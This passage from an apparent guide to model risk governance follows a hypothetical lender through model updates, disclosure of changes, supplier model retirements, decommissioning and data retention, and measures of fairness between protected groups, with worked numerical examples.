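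The rule on planned changes in the EU's Act is similar, and it explicitly covers systems that continue to learn in use. The provider must have determined the changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The main difference for a lender is that a credit provider in the EU sets its own limits and has to defend them only if an authority asks, whereas FDA can reject a manufacturer's limits as too loose.

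A plan for the lender's model might permit retraining twice a year on the same 212 features, for the same loans up to $25,000. It would require each new version to rank borrowers at least as well as the last and to change no more than 3 percent of decisions. A new data source or a different threshold would fall outside the plan. Version 4.3 would also fall outside it because it changes 5 percent of decisions, so it would need a full review. Falling outside the plan would not necessarily make it a substantial modification, because the legal test also depends on compliance and purpose.

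In Canada, banks asked the regulator, OSFI, how they could obtain approval for each change to a model that changes continuously. OSFI replied that they should set their own internal criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. It also expects a review after changes to algorithms, parameters or supporting components, and after significant changes in the data. It wants procedures for models that reset their own parameters, but it gives no numerical limits.

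Which version each new model is compared with matters more than the exact limit. Suppose a model relearns every night, and each night 0.2 percent of its decisions on a fixed set of 10,000 applications change. A rule that allows 1 percent a night would never raise an alarm, yet after 30 nights up to 6 percent of decisions could differ from those of the version the committee approved. The lender should compare each night's model with the last approved version. When the difference exceeds the limit, the system should keep using the most recent model within the limit until validators have reviewed the new one. The same comparison would also work for the cumulative check that CERRE proposes.

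Self-learning offers little for predicting defaults, because outcomes take a year to arrive. It makes more sense for card fraud, where customers report many false charges within days.

### Update opacity and disclosure above a threshold

Update opacity occurs when users cannot tell why a model now gives a different answer for the same case. Ferrario and Hatherley propose to address it by notifying users only of changes large enough to matter. Users would soon stop reading notices about every update, but without any notices they would rely on habits that no longer fit the model.

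Their method starts with a list of measurements, such as accuracy, stability and the effectiveness of human oversight, which the provider chooses before release. Let *m*(*t*) be the values of these measurements at time *t*, let *t*₀ be the date of deployment, and let *Δ* measure the distance between two sets of values. The provider discloses an update at time *t* if

*Δ*(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*)) > *ε*

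where *ε* is a threshold for that system. The rule applies to updates that remain within the limits of the original assessment. Larger changes call for reassessment or rollback, not just a notice.

Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a tool that advises emergency doctars whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. After eight months, new software in the hospitals' scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who does not know this keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred. The provider can show that the tool stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the proposal,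 a short notice on the screen would identify the affected group of patients and link to a comparison, while auditors would get the full technical record.

Whether the rule would have required that notice depends on which measurements the provider tracks. The paper suggests a simple distance, the sum of the absolute changes in each measurement. Suppose the provider tracks only ranking accuracy, which rises from 0.78 to 0.79 in the lender's release, and the approval rate, which rises from 0.60 to 0.61. The distance is then 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule requires no notice to underwriters, although one decision in twenty has changed. If the provider also tracks the share of decisions that match the original version, which falls from 1 to 0.95, the distance is 0.07 and the rule requires a notice. A provider that tracks only averages can therefore comply with the rule and still leave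 staff uninformed.

Comparing every update with the version at deployment catches slow drift, but it can miss a reversal. Suppose the lender announces version 4.3 and later releases version 4.4, which behaves almost exactly like version 4.2. The rule requires no notice because the distance from the original is close to zero, yet nearly 500 decisions have changed back for staff who have just got used to version 4.3. The lender should instead compare each update with the last version it told its staff about.

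Ferrario and Hatherley acknowledge that no single method determines the right measurements or thresholds, and that their rule does not specify what a notice should contain. They have not tested the rule on users. A notice also does not explain individual cases. If an underwriter asks about one applicant, staff can run both versions of the model on the applicant's saved inputs and show how the score changed, though finding out why it changed is harder. Any advice the lender gave the applicant on how to qualify may also be out of date after the update.

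The proposal still improves on a list of release notes. For version 4.3, the lender could send underwriters a notice saying which kinds of applicants are now more likely to be approved or refused, with two or three examples, and ask them to confirm that they have read it. The changed-decision analysis already contains the information needed for the notice.

### Changes made by suppliers

The lender can control its own releases, but a supplier may change a model without asking. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made this problem widely known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from about 50 to 76 percent. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10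 percent, largely because the newer version put extra formatting around the code. The code may have been no worse, but software that ran the answers unedited would have stopped working.

Those models are long out of date, and the study compared only two dates, so it could not show how much answers vary when the supplier changes nothing. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, answers varied about as much within a day as between days, so a different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed.

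The lender needs to know how much a model's output normally varies before it blames the supplier for a change. Suppose it uses a language model to flag unusual items in bank statements. It can run the same 200 old statements through the model every week. If repeated runs normally disagree on 10 percent of the statements, the number of flags that change from one week to the next will average about 20 and usually fall between 12 and 28. If 40 change, the lender should stop relying on the flags until it has investigated. The 200 statements should include difficult ones, since the flags on easy ones may stay the same through a major update.

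Many suppliers let customers pin a version by requesting a specific dated model instead of the current one. Pinning prevents most unannounced changes, though not those in the software that serves the model, and lets the lender run a new version in shadow before switching. It is just as useful for ordinary predictive products, such as the vendor's income estimate that feeds the lender's credit model.

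The law gives a deployer limited help in finding out about changes to a model. CERRE considers the AI Act largely silent on how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about them. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The notice clause in the lender's contract should therefore require at least 60 days' warning, a description of what has changed, and access to both versions throughout that period. Two weeks of shadow running and a proper review would take up much of the 60 days.

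A pinned version also lacks later improvements, including security fixes, and the supplier will eventually withdraw it. A lender that has stayed on one version for two years may then have to accept several updates at once and examine far more than 500 changed decisions. Testing each new version as it appears, even without adopting it, spreads out the work and shows early which tasks the next model will handle differently.

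## Retiring a model

Suppose the lender replaces its credit model, CR-014, with CR-031 for all lending decisions on 1 March 2028. The collections department's software still reads the CR-014 score every night to choose which borrowers to phone. If IT staff switch off the server that runs CR-014, that software will find blanks where the scores used to be. Depending on how its programmers handled blanks, it might keep using each borrower's last score for years, or treat everyone as zero risk and phone nobody.

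Few supervisors have written about retiring models. OSFI treats decommissioning as part of the model lifecycle. It expects an institution to notify everyone concerned, keep the retired model and its documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, identify any further requirements for a third-party model, and watch for effects on other systems. SR 26-2, the US guidance, has no section on retirement. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on machine learning governance, observed that accounts of the lifecycle often leave retirement out.

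### Deprecation, suspension, retirement and deletion

A deprecated model still works, but its owner has told users that it will be withdrawn, usually with a date and a replacement. Suspension stops a model temporarily, for example while staff trace a serious error, and the owner keeps everything needed to restart it. A retired model makes no more decisions, but a copy stays in the archive so that staff can investigate its past decisions. Deletion permanently destroys the model file or its data.

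A suspended model's passwords still work and its data feeds keep copying personal data, which is a problem if everyone forgets the suspension. The policy should therefore limit suspensions, perhaps to 90 days, after which the owner must restart or retire the model.

### Reasons to retire a model

OSFI's reasons for retiring a model include repeated monitoring breaches, excessive overrides by staff, changes in business or regulation, and obsolete data or methods. The lender can turn these into tests. It might consider retirement if two recalibrations within a year fail to bring defaults back into range, or if underwriters reverse more than 15 percent of the model's results. A model has lost its purpose if the lender stops offering the product or nobody has used the output for a year. A new law may forbid one of its inputs, and US federal agencies must stop certain uses of AI that do not comply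 with their rules. The model may also depend on software that no longer receives security fixes, or on a supplier that has announced a shutdown.

A trigger should prompt a decision about whether to retire the model, rather than shut it down automatically, unless the law or a supplier leaves no choice. A credit model that has become less accurate may still do better than 25 hastily hired underwriters.

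### A retirement policy applied to the old credit model

| Step | What the policy requires | What the lender does with CR-014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide | The body that approved the model signs a memo giving the reason and date | The model risk committee sets retirement for 1 June 2028 |
| 2. Find dependants | Staff search the inventory, logs, code and stored data | They find collections, a marketing spreadsheet and finance's yearly loss forecast |
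| 3. Replace | Every dependant gets an approved replacement, a manual process or an instruction to stop | Finance moves to CR-031, marketing stops, and collections needs a separate decision |
| 4. Give notice | Users learn the date, reason, replacement and a contact | The owner writes to all three departments on 1 March |
| 5. Run in parallel | Users compare old and new outputs before the switch | Collections sees both scores throughout April |
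| 6. Cut off access | IT blocks new users, then existing ones, then revokes credentials | IT hides the score in May and revokes all keys on 1 June |
| 7. Archive | Staff keep what they need to rebuild old decisions, and test it | Validators rebuild 60 random decisions from the archive |
| 8. Review past decisions | Validators ask whether the reason for retirement casts doubt on earlier results | They check a sample, because no fault prompted the change |
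| 9. Close the entry | The inventory records the date, reason, replacement, archive location and deletion dates | CR-014 stays in the list, marked "retired" |

Collections is the difficult case because its software phones every borrower whose predicted risk of default is above 7 percent. CR-014 predicts default within 12 months. Suppose CR-031 predicts it within 24, so its figures are higher and the software would phone 1,700 borrowers a month instead of 900. The department could raise the cut-off until it again selects 900 people, but they would not be the same 900. If 650 borrowers appear on both lists, the other 250 on the old list would be replaced by 250 different borrowers.

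The committee approved CR-014 only for lending decisions, and nobody has tested CR-031 on existing borrowers. The lender should not carry an unapproved use over to the new model by default. Until validators have checked CR-031's score for use in collections, the collections team could phone every borrower whose payment is five days late, which requires no model.

The notice should include more than the retirement date. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites software research that recommends timely warnings and information about alternatives. It adds that the habits people build around one language model may not transfer to a substitute that does the same job. The same is probably true of credit scores. If collections agents have learned to treat a score of 7 percent as a sign of trouble, the notice should tell them that it no longer is one on the new scale.

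In step 6, credentials matter as much as the server, because anyone who found a forgotten key for CR-014's data feed could still access applicants' bank records. IT staff should also cancel scheduled jobs, cloud storage and vendor licences that only the old model used.

Step 8 takes much longer when a fault caused the retirement. Suppose validators discover that CR-014 counted some joint debts twice from October 2027 to February 2028. The lender made about 50,000 decisions in those five months and refused 20,000 people. Staff correct the inputs and rescore the refusals. If they find 600 applicants who should have passed, the lender should reconsider their applications, as it would after a rollback.

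OSFI expects the inventory to include decommissioned models for a reasonable period. An employee answering a complaint in 2029 will look there first, and may be unable to find the archive if someone has removed the row for CR-014.

### Finding the systems that depend on a model

The inventory lists collections as a dependant of CR-014, but it may omit dependants added since its last update. The scoring service's log shows which accounts have requested scores. Staff should search at least the past 13 months of the log, because finance runs its loss forecast only in January.

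Even a complete log of requests to the service misses uses of copied scores. The service writes its scores to a database table, and the collections software reads the table without contacting the service. Staff therefore also need to search the database's query log and the code of other systems for the name of the score column. Neither search will find the marketing spreadsheet if someone once exported the table by hand, so the notice should ask people to report any copies they use.

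Pinterest has automated part of this search for the input variables in its recommendation models. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a live map of which models use each variable. Once no model uses a variable, staff stop models from loading it, then hide it in existing datasets, stop writing it to new ones, and finally stop recording it. People check each stage by hand because restoring a variable can be expensive.

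The lender can withdraw a score in the same order. Hiding the column in May is a test that breaks anything still reading it, but IT can restore the column within minutes. The column should stay hidden over a month end, when many reports run. Collections needs a working fallback before the test starts, or the test will harm borrowers.

Pinterest's results also show why a live trial is worth running. Arun and colleagues tested removing sets of 32, 48 and 59 variables from one search model. All three removals looked harmless in tests on stored data and after retraining, but a live trial ruled out the largest. The company removed the set of 48, which made up 43 percent of the model's inputs. A lender has more reason to be careful, because a bad refusal harms an applicant far more than a bad recommendation harms a search company.

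### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

While CR-014 was in service, the lender held applicants' data to decide on loans, monitor the model and answer complaints. After 1 June 2028 it needs the data only to answer complaints, collect on existing loans and meet record-keeping duties. Under the GDPR, these narrower purposes limit what it may keep, but the right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim.

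The lender can start from the retention periods it has already set for each kind of record, and delete whatever nobody needs to explain a past decision:

| Record | At retirement |
|---|---|
| Model file, code, feature definitions, approvals | Archive in full |
| Decision log | Move to restricted storage and delete when the retention period ends |
| Training snapshot | Delete once no open review or dispute needs it; keep its hash, summary statistics and a record of the deletion |
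| Developers' copies, test extracts, marketing's export | Delete now |
| Live data feeds | Stop now |

If the applicant who disputed her October 2025 refusal asks the lender to erase all her data, the lender can probably keep her entry in the decision log until the dispute ends. The dispute does not justify keeping a copy of her credit file in a data scientist's folder. When a dispute begins, the legal department should suspend deletion of the records that bear on it. In this case, those are her log entry and the files for version 4.1, not the data of everyone who applied that year.

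The archived model may contain personal data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that a model can memorise details such as credit card numbers, and that outsiders can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in its training data. The risk is probably greater for a language model the lender has fine-tuned on bank statements than for a conventional credit score. The lender should restrict access to an archived copy of the fine-tuned model as tightly as access to the statements.

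### Orders to delete a model

An organisation may be legally required to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, required the company to delete face recognition models trained on users' photos. In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without parental consent. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system and any algorithms derived from them.

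Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. If a company had to delete only the data, it could still benefit from that data by keeping the trained model. These three cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on how far the remedy extends.

Suppose the FTC orders a vendor to delete the model behind the lender's income estimate because it was trained on bank records that a budgeting app gathered by deception. The lender immediately loses that input. Whether CR-014 also counts as derived from the unlawful data depends on the wording of the order. Lineage records would show which versions used the estimate, and without them the lender could not show that any version was unaffected.

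Such an order also overrides the plan to archive the model. The lender could ask the FTC to let it keep a sealed copy until pending disputes end. If the FTC refuses, the decision log may be the only evidence left.

A company in this position might prefer to remove the influence of the unlawful data and keep the rest of the model, which researchers call machine unlearning. The dependable way is to retrain without the data. Retraining a model like CR-014 might take an afternoon, although the new version will change some decisions. Retraining a large language model could be prohibitively expensive, so researchers have looked for shortcuts that adjust the trained parameters directly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues judged such methods a "partial yet incomplete response".

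It is difficult to prove that a model has unlearned something. A developer can show that a language model no longer reproduces a certain bank statement in response to one prompt, but a different prompt might still produce it. Unlearning also does not affect scores already stored in other systems, or models trained on the first model's output.

### Supplier notice periods

The supplier of a hosted language model decides when to retire it, and the customer cannot keep a copy. The table draws on OpenAI's deprecation page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements up to 3 December 2026.

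| Supplier | Published notice | Recent example | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months, to 14 January 2027 | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, to 22 January 2027 | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | An earliest shutdown date for stable models, at least 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, to 1 December 2026 | A newer model answers instead |

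Providers may give less notice than their published periods. OpenAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 half the notice that its policy sets for general models. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's page gives no reason for shortening the notice for these models. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in early 2026.

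Notice periods can also change. An older edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* gave a standard period of at least six months. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* did not yet list image models among those with only three months' notice.

Google's practice of rerouting requests creates a different problem. A customer that asks for Gemini 2.5 Pro now gets an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the newer model's price. The application may keep running, although Google warns that interface changes can break it. For a lender this can be worse than an error message, because its log would record the wrong model and its underwriters would be deciding on loans with help from a version that nobody had approved.

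Rerouting can also come with little warning. In September, Google said in its release notes that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Six weeks later, it announced that two of them were deprecated. On 8 October, it announced that Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, was deprecated and would be rerouted that same day.

Retirement dates can differ between platforms that sell the same model. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own schedules for Claude. On its cloud platform, Google announces a stable model's retirement date after it releases the next stable version, and blocks new access a month before that date (*model versions*). A customer who found two different statuses for one model on Google's two platforms had to ask on a forum which applied (*Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*). Dates can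 also be postponed, as when Google extended one image model from October 2026 to March 2027 (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*). The lender's inventory should therefore record the platform as well as the model, and somebody should check the date every month.

### What developers did when models shut down

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for changes that moved applications away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn. The search found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement notice, and 3,933 of these concerned models that had already shut down. Two coders read a sample of 300 and judged 62 percent to be real migrations. Many of the others only updated a list of available models. Kim weighted the results to correct for this.

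An estimated 82 percent of real migrations came after the shutdown date. Coders classed only 40 percent of these late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of breakage, and 14 percent as tidying. Kim's abstract describes the applications as already failing by then, which these findings do not support for all of them. Repairs after a shutdown therefore made up about a third of all migrations. The true share could be higher, since developers do not always describe what went wrong, and the study misses projects that broke and never recovered.

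Longer notice was associated with earlier migration. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89 percent of migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots, and 13 percent of migrations were late. Kim estimates that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by 61 to 65 percent.

Longer notice seems to help users migrate on time, but the comparison rests on only 13 retirements. Users leaving the Assistants API also had to rewrite code, not just change a model name, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. Even with six months' notice, 97 percent of migrations from one OpenAI preview model were late.

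Neither an easier way to switch models nor experience of an earlier retirement made much difference to the timing of repairs. Some applications sent their requests through an intermediate layer that makes switching easier. Their repairs were fairly small, but 70 percent still came late. Kim also found 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements. Their repairs were late 73 percent of the time, both in the first retirement and in later ones.

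In 8 percent of the real migrations the coders examined, the software hid the error from its users. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The equivalent at the lender would be a statement checker that reported "no unusual items" whenever its language model was unavailable, so underwriters saw a clean record for everyone. The checker should instead display an error and send the file to a person.

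These are open-source projects, and many have no customers. A lender with an inventory and a named owner for each model should react sooner, but it also needs more time for approvals.

### Contract terms and a migration test set

The lender can work out how much notice it needs. Suppose it takes 3 weeks to find everything that uses a language model, 6 to test a replacement and adjust the instructions, 6 for validation and approval, 2 to run both models side by side and 4 for a limited release. That comes to 21 weeks, or almost five months. The 60 days' notice that the lender requires for ordinary updates would cover less than half of that time.

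| Term to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|
| Six months' notice of retirement or rerouting | Covers the 21 weeks, with some time for delays |
| An earliest end date, fixed at launch | Lets the lender plan before any notice arrives |
| Three months in which old and new models are both available | Allows a direct comparison |
| No rerouting without consent | Keeps unapproved versions out of loan decisions |
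| Notice to a shared mailbox, and an end date that software can read | Someone sees the warning even if one employee has left |
| For scoring models, a sealed copy or a promise to rescore disputed cases | The lender cannot archive a model it does not hold |
| Return and then deletion of the lender's data | Ends the supplier's access along with the service |

Some suppliers already offer parts of this. Microsoft's *model retirements* sets a generally available model's retirement date at 18 months after launch and commits to an overlap with the replacement. OpenAI provides a field that software can query for the shutdown date. A shared mailbox is needed because notices can go to a contractor who opened the account, and several developers in Kim's data learned of a retirement only from the error message.

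A small lender may not be able to negotiate any of these terms. Even a strong contract will probably have an exception, since Microsoft and OpenAI both reserve the right to retire a model early for security or safety reasons. The lender therefore needs a manual fallback for any hosted model it cannot do without, or it can run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where no supplier can switch it off.

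The lender should build its migration test set before any retirement notice arrives. The 200 bank statements it runs every week to detect changes are a start, but a replacement needs a harder test. A set of 500 might contain 300 random statements, 100 that underwriters found difficult, 50 that the current model once got wrong, and 50 with unusual layouts or languages. Two underwriters agree on the right answer for each statement.

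Suppose the old model gets 460 of the 500 right and the new one gets 465. The new model looks slightly better, but it may have corrected 30 errors and made 25 new ones. If 12 of the 25 involve joint accounts, the lender has found a fault that would affect every couple who applies. Kim cites research showing that overall scores hide such reversals, yet only 4.5 percent of the changes in the GitHub study mentioned an evaluation or a regression test.

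The set should also test the settings. Some replacements in Kim's study rejected instructions that the old model had accepted, so changing the model name was not enough to restore service. Anthropic's newest interface, introduced in October 2026, returns an error if a customer includes any temperature setting. A lender that had fixed the temperature at zero to make outputs more repeatable would have to remove the setting and measure again how much the answers vary.

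### Effects that outlast withdrawal

CR-014 still influences the lender's decisions after the last key has been revoked. The repayment records used to train CR-031 come mostly from people whom CR-014 approved. Customer files may still carry a "high risk" label that the old model assigned. Underwriters may keep refusing anyone with three recent credit enquiries because the old model tended to do so.

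Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives such remnants a name and argues that they fall into six types: lost trust, responsibility that nobody takes, lost skills, contaminated records, leftover procedures and harm without redress. The paper includes a question for identifying each type. For lost skills, an auditor would ask whether staff could do the job competently today without the system. The lender could check this by giving underwriters 100 old applications with the scores removed.

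The paper makes a conceptual argument and contains no new measurements. One of its two cases is Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's" before the company abandoned it. Frimpong suggests that the tool could have had a lasting effect on how recruiters judged applicants, but acknowledges that this is an inference and that no verified account shows it.

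The other case, a cancelled public system, is better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Official reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

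These figures, which Frimpong takes from official and human rights reports, show that harm can continue for years after an agency stops using a system. They do not measure how much of that harm the algorithm caused, since officials decided how to treat the families it flagged. They also do not test the claim that old categories and habits survive in an organisation, which would require comparing decisions from before, during and after the system's use.

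Frimpong also proposes a withdrawal protocol, numbered from 0 to 12, that overlaps with the policy above. It adds checks for contaminated records and leftover procedures, and asks the organisation to name an officer responsible for remaining harm. Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works, and Frimpong recognises that organisations might avoid it because an honest record of a failed system is also evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Frimpong therefore expects adoption mainly where regulators or large buyers insist on it, with some legal protection for organisations that report their failures in good faith.

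## Measuring differences between protected groups

In a later month, the lender approves 5,400 of its 10,000 applicants. It approves 3,600 of the 6,000 in group A, or 60 percent, and 1,800 of the 4,000 in group B, or 45 percent. The groups might be two ethnic groups, although the lender removed ethnicity from the model's inputs years ago.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Suppose a single input accounts for the whole gap: whether the applicant's credit file is less than five years old.

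| Credit file | Group A | Group B | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 432 of 1,200 approved | 1,008 of 2,800 approved | 36% |
| Five years or more | 3,168 of 4,800 approved | 792 of 1,200 approved | 66% |

Applicants with equally old files have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Group B does worse overall because 70 percent of its applicants have short files, compared with 20 percent in group A. Someone who guessed that every short-file applicant belonged to group B and everyone else to group A would be right 76 percent of the time, and a model with 212 inputs could probably do better. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) also point out, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, that a scoring rule with no access to a person's group can still be biased between groups.

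The gap may be justified if short files predict default. But deleting the attribute can also make a model wrong about one group. Suppose a simpler model uses only file length, and short-file applicants default at a rate of 14 percent in group A and 9 percent in group B. The model can learn only the average, 10.5 percent, so it refuses them all, including 2,800 people in group B whose risk is below the lender's 10 percent limit. Adding the attribute back to correct the score could count as disparate treatment. The lender therefore needs group data for testing, even if the model is not allowed to use it.

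### Approval rates and the four-fifths screen

Dividing group B's approval rate by group A's gives 0.75. Many developers compare this ratio with 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the EEOC's text (2024), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that its hiring test is valid for the job.

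The agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding where to look. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that it was never a legal definition of discrimination. Courts have accepted cases with ratios above four-fifths and rejected some with ratios below it. A lender that uses the rule is also applying a test designed for employment decisions.

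Even in employment, the screen may not last much longer. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, while noting that they were still in effect. The federal personnel office removed them from its hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. According to the National Law Review's summary, the EEOC's agenda projected that the Guidelines would be rescinded in a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026)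 advises employers to keep monitoring, because liability for disparate impact does not depend on the Guidelines.

Whatever happens to the screen, the lender still needs to know whether its gap could be due to chance. The usual test is

z = (*p*A − *p*B) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

where *p*A and *p*B are the two approval rates, *p* is the overall rate and *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants. If the true rates were equal, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty. The lender's z is 0.15/0.0102, or about 14.7, so chance is not a credible explanation.

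A small branch might approve 36 of 60 applicants from group A and 18 of 40 from group B. The rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z is only about 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Two more approvals in group B would raise the ratio to 0.83. DCI Consulting notes that for samples this small, Fisher's exact test generally gives a more accurate probability than the z test. Here, that probability is about one in six.

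*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* warned early on that the rule can produce large errors in both directions. If everyone at the branch had the same 54 percent chance of approval, one group's approval rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about a quarter of the time. Conversely, if the lender approved 60 percent of group A and 57 percent of group B across all 10,000 applicants, the ratio would be 0.95, well above four-fifths, but z would be 3.

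The ratio also depends on whether the lender compares approvals or refusals. If the lender approves 98 percent of group A and 92 percent of group B, the approval ratio is 0.94, but group B's refusal rate is four times group A's. The lender should therefore report the rates, the numbers of people and the z value along with the ratio. In the original example, group B would need 600 more approvals to match group A's rate.

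How the lender chooses those 600 matters. Picking them at random from the refused applicants in group B would bring the ratio to 1, but if their average risk is 20 percent, about 120 would default. Raghavan and Kim warn that developers can game such a ratio when they use it as a target during development.

### Error rates and calibration

Approval rates ignore whether the decisions were right. Let *Y* be 1 if an applicant would default and 0 if not, *S* the predicted risk and *G* the group. Four common measures are:

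| Measure | Formula for group *g* | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(refused given *Y* = 0, *G* = *g*) | Share of people who would repay but get no loan |
| False negative rate (FNR) | P(approved given *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*) | Share of people who would default but get a loan |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | P(*Y* = 1 given refused, *G* = *g*) | Share of refused people who would default |
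| Calibration | P(*Y* = 1 given *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s* | A 5 percent score means a 5 percent risk in each group |

Suppose that in both groups, 4 percent of the approved applicants default and 20 percent of the refused ones would have done so.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would repay | 1,920 | 1,760 |
| Refused, would default | 480 | 440 |
| Approved, repays | 3,456 | 1,728 |
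| Approved, defaults | 144 | 72 |
| Default rate among all applicants | 10.4% | 12.8% |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 35.7% | 50.5% |
| FNR | 23.1% | 14.1% |

Refused applicants in both groups would have defaulted at the same rate, one in five. But among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refuses half of group B and just over a third of group A.

The lender can check calibration among the people it approved. It has to estimate the first two rows, and therefore the false positive rates, from evidence such as its random approvals just above the threshold.

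### Why the measures cannot all be equal

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally likely to be right for both groups cannot also have the same error rates for both.

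The proof is short. Let *p* be a group's default rate. For each applicant, the lender refuses *p*(1 − FNR) people who would default. The PPV fixes how many people who would repay it refuses along with them. Dividing by the share who would repay gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In group A, the lender refuses 8 future defaulters per 100 applicants. At a PPV of 20 percent, it also refuses 32 of the 89.6 applicants who would repay, a false positive rate of 35.7 percent. In group B, it refuses 11 future defaulters and 44 of the 87.2 who would repay, a false positive rate of 50.5 percent. If the lender raised group B's false negative rate to group A's 23.1 percent and kept the PPV at 20 percent, group B's false positive rate would still be 45 percent. The first term of the formula differs between the groups, so at least one of the others must differ too.

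The lender could instead make both error rates equal, perhaps by setting a looser threshold for group B. Then 24 percent of the people it refused in group B would have defaulted, compared with 20 percent in group A. Its approved borrowers in group B would default at a rate of 5 percent instead of 4. Separate thresholds also raise the problem of disparate treatment.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. They ask for calibration in each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for repayers in both groups. Call those two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its default rate, so

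0.104*x* + 0.896*y* = 0.104
0.128*x* + 0.872*y* = 0.128

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *x* − *y* = 1, so *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Every defaulter must score 100 percent and every repayer zero, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can be met only if the groups have equal default rates.

### Replies to the incompatibility result

One reply is that unequal error rates are weak evidence of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that a group's false positive rate depends heavily on how risk is spread within the group. If the lender attracted 1,000 very safe new applicants from group B and approved them all, the group's false positive rate would fall from 50.5 to 39.2 percent, but the 1,760 people it wrongly refused would be no better off. Calibration is also weak evidence of fairness, because a lender could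 give all 4,000 original applicants in group B the group's average risk of 12.8 percent, which is a calibrated score, and refuse them all.

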